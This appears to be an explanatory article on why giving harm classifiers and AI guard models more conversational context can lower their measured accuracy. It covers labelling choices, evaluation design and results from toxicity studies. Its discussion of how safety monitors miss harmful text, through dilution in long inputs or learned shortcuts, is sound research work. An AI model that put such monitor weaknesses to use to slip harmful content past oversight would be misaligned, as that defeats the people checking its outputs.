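# Why more conversational context can make harm classifiers less accurate

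## What harm classifiers read and how context can mislead them

A harm classifier scores text as harmful or harmless. Online forums use these classifiers to find insults and threats in users' comments. Companies that run AI chatbots use one to check the user's request and another to check the model's reply. Operators define "harmful" differently. It may cover rudeness that drives people out of a discussion, instructions for building a weapon, or any breach of a written policy.

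The target message is the one being judged. Everything else the classifier receives is context: earlier turns of the conversation, documents retrieved by a search system, and the output of software tools. Adding context often doesn't make a classifier more accurate, and sometimes makes it much less accurate, even though people use context to work out what somebody meant. The explanation lies partly in how classifiers work and partly in how loosely people use the phrase "adding context".

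### Encoders, guard models and probes

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. To build a harm classifier, developers fine-tune an encoder, which means they train it further on text labelled harmful or harmless. The best-known encoder is BERT. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and accepts either one text or a pair, as *BERT* (2018) explains. Developers can therefore include context by supplying the earlier conversation as one half of the pair and the target message as the other. The network relates every token to every other, across both halves, and a small output layer then computes a probability for each class. BERT takes at most 512 tokens, and the software cuts off the excess, as *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) notes. If the software keeps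 the beginning of a long conversation and cuts the end, it removes the target message.

Newer encoders have a similar design. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes one that reads a prompt and an optional reply in a single pass. It has separate output layers for whether the request is harmful, whether the model complied, and whether the reply is harmful.

A guard model is a language model that a developer has trained or prompted to act as a harm classifier on an AI system's inputs or outputs. It usually receives one long text containing instructions, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation. It answers in words, "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes after several paragraphs of reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that judges a message, a reply or a full chat under whatever policy the developer supplies. A conventional classifier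 never receives the policy and has to infer it from examples that people labelled under it, so its behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input is hard to predict.

Some guard models give a running score instead of a written answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version with two added output layers, one that scores the user's prompt and one that scores each token of the reply as the chatbot produces it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard that also scores replies token by token. This guard does not score the prompt but still reads it, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

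An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model computes for every token as it processes a conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes on Google's language model to look for requests that would help a cyberattack. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of learned weights and averages the results over all tokens. Unlike an encoder, a probe receives some information about the earlier conversation even when it scores only the target message, because each token's activations reflect the tokens before it.

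### From a score to a verdict

An encoder or a probe produces a number, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, the probe flags a text when σ(f(X) + b) > τ, where X holds the activations, f is the probe, b is a learned constant, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. A classifier that scores many tokens, chunks or turns also needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict, such as taking their average or maximum.

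A guard model that writes its answer doesn't show this step, but evaluators can calculate a comparable number from its internal scores. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) subtracts the model's score for "safe" from its score for "unsafe"; a positive margin means that "unsafe" is the more likely answer. Because the model writes its verdict as text, the output sometimes fits neither answer, and the evaluator must decide how to count it. *LongGuard* counts it as a wrong verdict.

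The choice of τ trades false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues choose the value that minimises a weighted average of error rates on held-out validation data. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The first weight is large because attacks are rare among real requests. Na describes a different practice, in which the operator fixes a small tolerable rate of false alarms and measures the share of harmful texts the classifier still catches.

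The usual measures all come from one small table. Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71.

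Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the test set. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, as may well be the case in real traffic, the same classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 1.6%. Comparing F1 with and without context therefore means little unless both scores come from the same mix of messages.

ROC AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots unsafe recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. A guard model that only writes "safe" or "unsafe" gives a single point instead of a curve. For this reason, *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026), which compares encoders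 with guard models, omits the AUC from its main results table.

The AUC helps distinguish two ways that context can harm a classifier's performance. If extra text lowers every score by the same amount, unsafe recall and the false-positive rate both fall at the old threshold, but the ranking and the AUC do not change, and lowering the threshold restores the original results. If the extra text instead pushes harmful items below harmless ones, the AUC falls, and changing the threshold cannot correct the ranking.

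### Why an ideal classifier cannot lose and a trained one can

Statistics gives a precise form to the hunch that more information should help. Let M be the target message, C the context and Y the correct label, and suppose that the probabilities connecting them are fully known. The best possible classifier flags a message whenever harm is more likely than not, given what it has in front of it. Statisticians call the error rate of this classifier the Bayes error, and it obeys

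Bayes error given (M, C) ≤ Bayes error given M.

Any rule that uses only the message is also a rule for message and context together, one that gives the context no weight. So the best rule that can use both must be at least as good as the best rule that uses only the message.

Suppose the message "Do it tonight" appears in 100 conversations and is harmful in 40 of them. A classifier that reads only this message does best by always labeling it harmless, which produces 40 errors. Now suppose the previous turn is about a grudge in 50 of the conversations, 35 of them harmful, and about housework in the other 50, 5 of them harmful. The best rule is then to flag the message after a grudge and pass it after housework. This rule wrongly flags 15 harmless messages and misses 5 harmful ones, for a total of 20 errors. If the previous turn carried no information, with 20 harmful cases in each half, the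 best rule would still pass every message and make 40 errors.

Even in this example, where context helps overall, it causes the classifier to misjudge fifteen harmless messages that followed a grudge and that it had classified correctly without context. Each of these changes is called a negative flip. The inequality is about the average over all messages, so a few negative flips do not show that context has reduced accuracy overall. Judging that also requires counting the errors that context corrected.

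The argument assumes that the probabilities are known, but a trained classifier has to estimate from a finite set of examples which parts of the input matter. *Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a review of the field by Jain, Duin and Mao (2000), explains that extra features never raise the error when the probabilities are known, but can when they are estimated from few training examples relative to the number of features. Researchers call this the peaking phenomenon because performance rises as features are added, then declines.

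Jain and colleagues reproduce an example by the statistician G. V. Trunk in which every added feature is useful. Two classes are equally common. Feature i averages 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other, with the same random spread in both, so each feature helps to tell the classes apart but helps less than the one before. If the averages are known, the error shrinks towards zero as features are added. If they must be estimated from n labelled examples, the error eventually climbs towards one half, the same as random guessing, because each later feature adds a little information and a new estimation error, and the errors add up faster. With n = 10, Trunk's formula gives an error of about 18% from one feature, 8% from ten, 10% from a hundred and 24% from a thousand. With the same thousand features, a classifier given the true averages would err about 0.3% of the time.

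It is unclear how far Trunk's example applies to conversations. Words are not independent measurements, and a guard model has learned a great deal about language before anyone trains it to detect harm, so we cannot use the example to predict how much accuracy, if any, a modern classifier would lose. But it does show that even relevant, truthful context can lower accuracy if the classifier has not had enough examples to learn how to use it. Most conversational context is also less helpful than Trunk's features. When a 20-word message follows 2,000 words of conversation, the context is a hundred times as long as the message, and any of its words may correlate by chance with the label in the training data.

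### Three different changes that people call "adding context"

The inequality also assumes that adding the context does not change the correct label, Y, but in practice it may. An invented dialogue shows how much depends on this assumption.

Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, are chatting before a meeting. Ben writes, "Put it in his coffee before he sits down, he won't notice." On its own, this sounds like a plan to drug someone. Suppose annotators, the people who label the data, mark it as harmful, and a classifier gives it a harm score of 0.9, above the threshold of 0.5. When the developer gives the classifier more of the conversation, the score drops to 0.3.

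If Ana's earlier messages are about the projector and the room booking, they have no bearing on the coffee. The label is therefore still "harmful", and the drop to 0.3 is a negative flip that produces a false negative. Chen and colleagues test this situation by inserting a short labelled sample into neutral Wikipedia passages and checking whether the guard's verdict still matches the sample's label. The passages are irrelevant by design, so a detection lost when they are added counts as an error.

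If Ana has instead just written that their boss bet her a lunch he could taste sweetener in his coffee, Ben's message is about the bet and is harmless. The score of 0.3 is then right, and the earlier 0.9 was wrong. Ben's message is context-sensitive, meaning that its correct label changes once the context is known. But if the test set keeps the label from annotators who read only Ben's line, the evaluation will record the lower score as a miss, and an improved classifier will appear to have got worse.

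Context can make a comment look more or less toxic. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of both from discussions among Wikipedia editors. One comment about burning looked toxic to annotators until they read the preceding post, which was about a flame in a gay pride emblem. Another, "Pigs Are People Too", looked toxic only to annotators who knew that it answered a question about a lesbian user.

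In a final version of the example, the bet stays, but a few lines later Ana says she will publish a colleague's home address unless he stops complaining about her. Ben's message is still harmless, but the conversation as a whole is harmful. If the developer now asks for a verdict on the entire exchange, 0.3 is again a false negative, this time because the classifier missed Ana's threat, which has nothing to do with the coffee. Since the 0.9 was for one message and the 0.3 is for the whole conversation, the difference between them doesn't measure a gain or loss in accuracy.

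A turn-level label is a verdict on one message, and a conversation-level label is a verdict on the whole exchange. A single phrase in a guard model's instructions can determine which one it produces. Under the template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), the model receives a conversation but must assess only the last message from the user or the agent. Under a nearly identical template in *DynaGuard* (2025), it must assess all of the agent's messages. Both templates require the first line of output to be "safe" or "unsafe", so the two kinds of label look the same. *UniGuard* (2026) makes the choice earlier, in the training data, with instructions to label the assistant's behaviour across the conversation and not just the user's request.

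Adding context can lower a classifier's measured accuracy for several reasons, and more than one may apply. The added context may change the correct labels while the test set keeps the old ones. The input may differ from the training data, as when a classifier that learned from short, isolated messages has to judge long conversations. The classifier may have learned a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a text harmful. Lenin and colleagues, for example, describe guards that judge the prompt and disregard the reply. The cause may also be dilution, the loss of signal when harmful text becomes a smaller share of the input. If ten tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, a probe that averages the scores gives 0.5 for a text of twenty tokens and 0.001 for a text of ten thousand.

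## Deciding what the label refers to

Annotators can judge a message alone or read the conversation first, and this choice determines what a classifier can learn from their labels. If the annotators never saw the context, it holds no information about their labels beyond what is in the message. The Bayes error is then the same with and without context, and a classifier that receives the context can at best learn to ignore it. If the annotators read the conversation, the context can be informative, and a classifier that receives only the message will make some errors that training cannot remove.

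### The same tweets labelled twice

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) measured how far the two kinds of label differ by having crowd-workers label 8,018 English tweets twice. The tweets came from a public collection of about 100,000, and each had at least one earlier tweet in its thread. The sample probably under-represents serious abuse, because only 38% of the collection's abusive tweets were still available, compared with 55% of the harmless ones, perhaps because users had deleted the abusive tweets or Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted them.

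Three workers judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. In the first round, they saw the earlier tweets in the thread and were told to take them into account. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. They called 1,472 tweets abusive without context (18%) and 800 with it (10%). In one tweet that looked abusive alone, a user swears and announces that he is hanging up. The previous tweet, in which a friend describes with a lot of swearing a phone call he is about to make, shows that the user is joking.

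| Earlier tweets in the thread | Tweets | Abusive when judged alone | Abusive when judged in context | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20% | 12% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 18% | 10% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14% | 6% | 56% |

Tweets from longer threads looked less abusive even to workers who couldn't see the thread, possibly because long threads are friendlier. Reading more context therefore doesn't explain the whole drop from 12% to 6%. But the relative drop grows with thread length, which fits the idea that workers judge fewer tweets abusive when they see more context.

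Menini and colleagues also checked each tweet against a list of profanities and computed the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables. The correlation between profanity and the abusive label was 0.77 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the thread. A classifier trained on the first set of labels can therefore do well by detecting swear words, which is much less useful for predicting the second set.

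The overall effect of context differs between platforms. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that it slightly raised perceived toxicity on Wikipedia, while *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) reports large changes in both directions on Reddit. Annotators sorted the replies in 6,846 comment-and-reply pairs into hate, neutral and "counter-hate", which means objecting to someone else's hate. "A brick is more effective" looked neutral until annotators read the comment it replied to, which proposed hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

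Showing annotators the parent comment changed 38.3% of the labels. The published figures imply that the overall share of hate rose only from about 25% to 28%, so comparing the totals alone would have hidden most of the effect. The 38.3% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, because Yu and colleagues searched for conversations containing hate words and used a category that is hard to recognise without the parent. Different people also labelled the two versions, so some of the changes come from disagreement between annotators.

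A changed label does not prove that a message is context-sensitive. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reports one author's review of the 1,070 tweets in the Menini data whose labels changed when workers saw the context. Context was needed to judge 55% of them. In 21%, the workers had misjudged the isolated tweet, which was abusive or harmless regardless of what came before it. In another 10%, the contextual label was wrong, possibly because the tone of the thread had misled the workers, and the remaining 14% were unclear with or without context. This is one person's reading, but it suggests that counting changed labels may overstate context-sensitivity by nearly a factor of two.

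### Separating harder labels from harm done by context

Menini and colleagues then trained classifiers on both sets of labels and reported macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless tweets. BERT scored 0.893 at predicting the isolated labels from the tweet alone. It scored 0.766 at predicting the contextual labels when also given one earlier tweet from the thread, and 0.756 when given all of them. The number of earlier tweets made no statistically significant difference.

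Almost all of the loss was in the abusive class. F1 for harmless tweets stayed at 0.96, while F1 for abusive tweets fell from 0.826 to 0.572 with one earlier tweet as context. Unsafe recall dropped from 87% to 52%. Two older kinds of classifier lost even more.

Far fewer tweets are labeled abusive in the contextual dataset, and having fewer examples of abuse to learn from could by itself make a classifier less accurate. To test this, Menini and colleagues cut both datasets to 800 abusive and 6,456 harmless tweets. BERT then scored 0.903 on the isolated version and between 0.766 and 0.783 on the contextual one. Neither dataset size nor class balance therefore explains the gap, which they attribute to "the way in which the task is modeled".

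That phrase covers two changes made at once. The contextual experiment had different labels and also a different input. It is tempting to read the drop from 0.89 to 0.76 as damage done by reading context, but the same drop could occur if context helped the classifier and the contextual labels were simply much harder to predict. Telling these apart requires four experiments on the same messages:

| | Classifier reads the message only | Classifier reads message and context |
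|---|---|---|
| Labels from the message alone | A: 0.893 | B: not reported |
| Labels from the message in context | C: not reported | D: 0.756 to 0.766 |

The total drop then splits into two parts:

A − D = (A − C) + (C − D).

A − C is the drop in score caused by harder labels, since the input stays the same. C − D is the net drop caused by reading context, and it is negative if context helps. Suppose A is 0.89 and D is 0.76. If C were 0.70, the harder labels would have lowered the score by 0.19 and reading context would have raised it by 0.06. If C were 0.80, the labels would have lowered the score by 0.09 and reading context would have lowered it by a further 0.04. The published scores are consistent with both possibilities.

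The labels in Experiment B come from people who never saw the context. The context therefore cannot help predict those labels, so A − B measures only distraction. C − D combines the effects of distraction and useful information.

The four experiments need to use the same training and test messages. They also need the same share of harmful items, or a measure such as the AUC that doesn't depend on that share. Each classifier should train on the kind of label it is tested on. Pavlopoulos and colleagues came close to this design. They trained classifiers on both kinds of label, with and without the parent comment, but tested all of them on contextual labels only.

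Anuchitanukul and colleagues give an approximate value for the missing C. They used the Menini tweets with contextual labels, after correcting the labels they thought wrong and removing the unclear cases. BERT reached an F1 of 0.403 on the toxic class from the tweet alone, and 0.390 with the thread as the other half of the input pair, as Menini's group had done. The best of several designs that process the thread separately reached 0.413. Adding the thread therefore changed F1 by about 0.01 in either direction, whereas the abusive-class F1 in the original experiment fell by about 0.25, so most of that fall probably came from the labels.

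The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Anuchitanukul and colleagues made their own split. Their 956 test tweets apparently include 395 whose label had changed, which makes the test unusually hard. It should also favour classifiers that are given the thread, which makes their tiny gain more striking.

On two Reddit datasets with contextual labels, adding context to the classifier's input also had small effects. Yu and colleagues got a weighted F1 of 0.58 from the reply alone and 0.61 with the parent added, which was not a statistically significant difference. Their best classifier used the parent and extra training data and reached 0.64, significantly better than 0.58. But a classifier with the same extra data and no parent reached 0.61, and they don't report testing the difference between 0.61 and 0.64. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) reports 0.745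 from the comment alone and 0.742 with the earlier comments joined to it. A network that follows the links between replies reached 0.762.

### Predicting which messages depend on context

If few messages are context-sensitive, it is hard to train a classifier on them or to test whether it has learned to handle them. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues set out to find such messages efficiently. They sampled 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a public collection in which about ten annotators had judged each post without seeing its parent, the post it replied to. They then had five new annotators judge each post with the parent visible. One example is the post "Keep the hell out", which sounds rude on its own but was a reply to someone asking for the title of a film.

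For each post p, the toxicity score s is the fraction of annotators who called it toxic, and the sensitivity is

δ(p) = s(p, without context) − s(p, with context).

A positive δ means that context made the post look less toxic. The score stayed the same for 66.1% of the posts, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the scores were rounded to a toxic or non-toxic verdict, 94.7% of the posts had the same verdict with and without context.

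The different panel sizes inflate the number of changed scores. Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of calling a post toxic, whether or not the parent is visible. A panel of ten and a panel of five will give different scores about 73% of the time. The smaller panel's score will be lower in 41% of cases and higher in 32%, so part of the apparent softening effect could occur even if context had no influence. The rounded verdicts are less likely to change by chance, but they still can when annotators split evenly on a post.

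Xenos and colleagues next trained a BERT model to predict δ, a task they call context-sensitivity estimation. The model reads only the target post. Adding the parent post in simple ways did not improve it, perhaps because readers can often tell that a post such as "NO!!" needs context without seeing that context. They counted a post as context-sensitive when δ exceeded the sum of the two panels' standard errors, and the model's AUC on this measure was 80.5%.

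They then used the model to pick the 250 most promising posts out of about two million, and had annotators label them in context. By the same criterion, 99 of the 250 were context-sensitive (39.6%), compared with 43 of 250 random posts (17.2%). At those rates, finding 100 such posts would take about 250 labelled posts with the model and 580 without it. The criterion is lenient, and some posts in both groups must have passed it by chance. Chance differences are also larger for posts that divide opinion, so the model may partly be finding controversial posts. In the model's favour, annotators more often said the parent was useful for the posts it picked.

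Such a collection also makes the effect of context easier to see. Xenos and colleagues gave Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, either the post alone or the post joined to its parent, and compared its scores with those from people who had seen the parent. Adding the parent made no visible difference over the whole dataset, but it clearly reduced the error on posts whose human score had changed by at least 0.2 when people saw the parent. With either input, the error was larger on the more context-sensitive posts, probably because Perspective was trained on labels given without context.

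### Labels for conversations with AI systems

The same choice arises for chatbots, where a labelling team must also decide whose messages to judge. CASE-Bench, which *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes and reuses, contains 450 risky requests, each with one context that should make it safe to answer and one that should make it unsafe. Twenty-one annotators judged every combination. The effect of context depended on the subject. Annotators called all requests about child-related crimes unsafe in both contexts. Context also made no significant difference for requests about evading the police, non-sexual explicit content or promoting social stereotypes. *Useless but Safe?* leaves out these four of the 45 categories, and a labelling team could likewise save money by skipping contextual labels where a pilot finds that context hardly matters.

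Labeling a chatbot's reply often requires at least the user's preceding message. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels replies from Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. Under its guidelines, annotators judge each reply in light of the message before it, because a response that comforts someone with a minor worry can harm someone in acute danger.

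In other projects, raters or judges consider more than one exchange. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers spoken dialogues, instructs raters to consider every turn, not only the last. *CompanionSafe* (2026) labels single replies in harmful conversations by finding the first one that a judge cited as evidence of harm. The conversation ending with that reply becomes an unsafe example, and the conversation ending with the chatbot's previous reply becomes a safe one. The two share nearly all their context, so a guard model has to learn what changed in the last exchange. The method depends on the judge citing the right reply. If the harm began two replies earlier, the example labeled safe contains it.

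Annotators can also mark the turns and passages that make a conversation unsafe, as they did for *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026). Its dataset keeps ambiguous cases for evaluation. Marking the evidence lets a developer check whether a guard reached the right verdict for the right reason, which isn't possible with a single "unsafe" label on a long conversation.

In *AICompanionBench* (2026), six language models screened the conversations, and one trained annotator then assigned each remaining conversation to a category. The annotator later revised the labels while looking at the models' predictions. The benchmark tests language models as judges of safety, so any label changed to match their predictions makes them look more accurate. It would have been better for a second person to check the labels without seeing the predictions.

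### A labelling procedure

The label should have a written definition based on how the classifier will be used. The definition should state which text the verdict covers, such as the user's last message or the chatbot's last reply, and what else the classifier will receive. Annotators should normally see the same material. In the Reddit data that Nouri and colleagues used, annotators could see the whole preceding thread, including images, but the classifiers received only text from a trimmed version of the thread. Some of those labels may therefore depend on information the classifiers did not receive.

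To learn which messages need context, annotators should label a random sample of real traffic with and without it, using a separate panel of equal size for each condition. A third panel should repeat one of the conditions. Disagreement between the two panels that saw the same thing measures the noise, and only label changes beyond that level are evidence of context-sensitivity. If few labels change, a sensitivity estimator like the one Xenos and colleagues built can find more examples for training. The random sample should be kept separate for testing, because the enriched one would overstate how common such messages are. The estimator may also be biased towards posts that sound toxic but turn out to be harmless. To find messages like "Do it tonight", which sound harmless but may not be, annotators should also read ordinary-looking messages from conversations that users have reported.

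How much context to show depends partly on what annotators will read. Yu and colleagues showed only the parent comment because they were concerned that a full conversation would bias annotators' judgement. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found in early trials that workers who received more of the preceding comments tended to ignore them all. Trained annotators under expert supervision did read full threads for the Reddit data that Nouri and colleagues used. For crowd-workers, a sensible compromise is to show the preceding message and let them open earlier ones, while the software records how far back they go. That record also roughly indicates how much context the classifier needs. For harm that builds up over many turns, annotators need the whole conversation from the start.

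Annotation tasks need to be designed so that people read the context. Yu and colleagues first showed annotators the parent alone. After a delay proportional to its length, annotators could click to reveal the target, and after another delay they could submit a label. The researchers also blocked anyone who submitted more than ten tasks at an average of under five seconds each. Pavlopoulos and colleagues added a question asking whether the parent was less toxic than the target, more toxic or equally toxic, which nobody can answer without reading the parent. Menini and colleagues made one item in five a test item with a known answer. Such items work best here if the context reverses the right answer, because an annotator who skips the context will then fail them.

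Finally, researchers should keep every annotator's vote and both kinds of label, and ask annotators whether the context affected their decision. Annotators of the Reddit data used by Nouri and colleagues said context was critical in about a third of the abusive comments, which made it possible to report accuracy separately for those comments. A second reader should then review the labels that changed, without seeing any classifier's output, and sort them, as Anuchitanukul and colleagues did, into real effects of context, mistakes in either round, and messages that remain unclear.

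## Testing whether context helps or hurts

Once people who read the conversation have labelled the messages, a developer can test whether a classifier performs better when it is also given the conversation. Published experiments often leave out part of this test. Menini and colleagues, for example, did not keep the labels fixed when they changed the input.

### A fair comparison

The two runs should use the same messages, labels and kind of classifier, with the same training examples and tuning effort, and differ only in whether the classifier sees the context. The developer should use validation data to set a separate threshold for each version, so that both have the same false-positive rate. Otherwise a general drop in scores on longer inputs will look like a loss of ability to detect harm. The developer should also check that the software hasn't cut off the end of long inputs, and train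 each version several times, because results vary between training runs.

Since both versions judge the same messages, the most useful figures are how many verdicts context corrects and how many it spoils. Suppose context corrects 45 verdicts and spoils 30 in a test of 2,000 messages. Accuracy rises by 15 messages, or 0.75 percentage points. If context made no real difference, each of the 75 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. This calculation is known as McNemar's test, and its result here is only weak evidence of a gain, even with 2,000 messages.

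The developer should then report results separately for context-sensitive messages and the rest. A gain on a small group can disappear in the overall average, as it did when Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective with and without the parent post.

For messages that do not depend on context, a further run can show why adding context changes the classifier's verdicts. This run pairs each message with the parent of a different message. If the mismatched parent lowers accuracy as much as the real one, the errors come from adding text, whatever it contains. If only the real parent lowers accuracy, the classifier is probably reacting to something in that particular conversation, such as an insult from the previous speaker.

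### No reliable gain on Wikipedia comments

Pavlopoulos and colleagues first tested how often context changes people's judgement of whether a comment is toxic. They drew 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and had two separate groups of crowd-workers label them. Three workers from each group judged each comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it, so the number labelled toxic rose from 11 without context to 16 with it. Given the sample size, the true rate of differing labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, and some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

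To train classifiers, the researchers collected labels for another 20,000 comments. They wanted both groups to label every comment, but keeping the groups separate left only about 20 workers in each, and the work went too slowly. Instead, workers labelled 10,000 comments without context and a different 10,000 with it, finding 59 toxic comments in the first set and 151 in the second.

The classifiers took in the parent comment in different ways:

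- A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. In the context-aware version, a second BiLSTM read the parent, and the final layers received the output of both.
- BERT read the target while a BiLSTM read the parent, because two copies of BERT did not fit in the memory of the researchers' graphics card. In another version, BERT read the parent and the target as a pair.
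- Perspective, and a BERT model fine-tuned on 100,000 Civil Comments, had learned from isolated comments. The researchers simply joined the parent and the target into one text at test time.

They tested every classifier on comments labelled in context, using five random splits of the data. The table gives the average AUC in per cent, with its standard error.

| Classifier | Labels used in training | Target only | Parent added |
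|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Without context | 56.5 ± 1.4 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| BiLSTM | With context | 56.4 ± 1.5 | 58.0 ± 2.7 |
| BERT, BiLSTM reads parent | Without context | 75.9 ± 2.7 | 74.6 ± 3.1 |
| BERT, BiLSTM reads parent | With context | 73.5 ± 1.5 | 74.5 ± 1.8 |
| BERT reads both as a pair | Without context | 75.9 ± 2.7 | 73.3 ± 3.9 |
| BERT reads both as a pair | With context | 73.5 ± 1.5 | 73.5 ± 3.4 |
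| BERT trained on Civil Comments | Without context | 78.1 ± 1.5 | 81.7 ± 2.2 |
| Perspective | Without context | 79.3 ± 2.9 | 81.9 ± 2.8 |

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from adding context. BERT's score fell from 75.9 to 73.3 with context and Perspective's rose from 79.3 to 81.9, but both changes are small compared with the standard errors. The experiment doesn't show a reliable gain from context or prove a loss.

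The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of two or three AUC points in either direction. Only about 30 of the 2,000 comments in each test set were toxic, so a single AUC of 76% has a standard error of about 5 points by the usual formula.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context-sensitive comments were too rare for the classifiers to learn from, and too rare to matter much in the test. The training data were certainly thin, with only about 90 toxic comments among the 6,000 labelled in context. It is less clear that context-sensitive comments were too rare to affect the AUC. In the sample of 250, nine of the 16 comments that were toxic in context had looked harmless without it. If the proportion was roughly similar in the larger set, a classifier that understood the parent comment could have improved its ranking a good deal. Nine comments are too few to support a firm conclusion,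 but they hint that the results were flat because the classifiers failed to use the parent comment, not because it contained nothing useful.

The two largest gains went to the classifiers that had never seen a parent comment in training, and they may have improved without understanding how the reply relates to its parent. If rude replies tend to follow rude comments, adding a rude parent comment to the input raises the scores of replies that are more likely to be toxic. The same effect would cause the classifier to flag a polite answer to an insult.

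### How few spoiled verdicts cancel the gain

A short calculation shows why a rare benefit is easy to lose. Let s be the share of messages that are context-sensitive. Suppose context corrects the verdict on a share a of these messages and spoils the verdict on a share b of the others. Then

change in accuracy = s·a − (1 − s)·b,

which is negative once b exceeds a·s/(1 − s). With s at 5.2%, the break-even point is b ≈ 0.055a.

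In 10,000 messages, 520 would be context-sensitive and 9,480 would not. If adding context corrects the verdicts on half of the 520, the classifier gains 260 correct verdicts, but it loses about as many if context also turns 2.7% of the other verdicts from right to wrong. Even if context corrected all 520, overall accuracy would fall if more than about 5.5% of the other verdicts became wrong.

These numbers are illustrative, since Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not measure a or b. The formula also concerns accuracy, not AUC, which depends on how the classifier ranks messages. Testers can estimate b by adding irrelevant text and counting the verdicts that change, as researchers have done for guard models.

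Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If the 260 spoiled verdicts are all false alarms, they outnumber the toxic comments in the larger Wikipedia set, where workers found 151 in 10,000. A forum's moderators would notice these false alarms even though accuracy had not changed.

The break-even point changes quickly with s, the share of context-sensitive messages. In the sample that Xenos and colleagues enriched using their estimator, 39.6% of posts counted as context-sensitive. At that share, a classifier that used context to correct half of the context-sensitive messages could introduce errors on about a third of the others and still break even. Adding context can therefore raise the same classifier's accuracy on one test set and lower it on another.

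### Why published results disagree

In *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), extra turns made simple classifiers worse and hardly affected BERT. But *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) found that dialogue context helped BERT, and *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains from context on Twitter. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) found marginal and inconsistent effects. These experiments used very different messages.

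| Experiment | Messages | How researchers chose them | Context-sensitive share | Effect of earlier text on encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 20,000 Wikipedia comments | At random | About 5% | AUC −2.7 to +3.6 points |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | 6,837 messages to chatbots | Mostly with keyword lists | Not measured | Macro F1 −0.7 to 0 points |
| Dinan and colleagues | 30,000 chat replies | Workers wrote offensive replies to evade classifiers | Not measured, probably high | F1 +3.7 to +7.4 points |
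| Alharthi and colleagues | 153,144 replies on Twitter | Replies to tweets from 2,367 accounts | Not measured, probably near zero | F1 unchanged |
| Dencker and colleagues | 7,388 replies, mostly tweets | Mostly political tweets, some found by hate keywords | Not measured | F1 for hate −18 to +2 points |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the classifiers. Cercas Curry and colleagues compared BERT with a support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network, both of which take word counts as input. The SVM here adds up a learned weight for each word. The scores are macro F1 in per cent.

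| Classifier | User's message only | Chatbot's preceding turn added | One more turn from each added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 84.4 | 82.7 | 74.5 |
| Small neural network | 83.8 | 80.1 | 74.0 |
| BERT | 88.9 | 89.0 | 88.2 |

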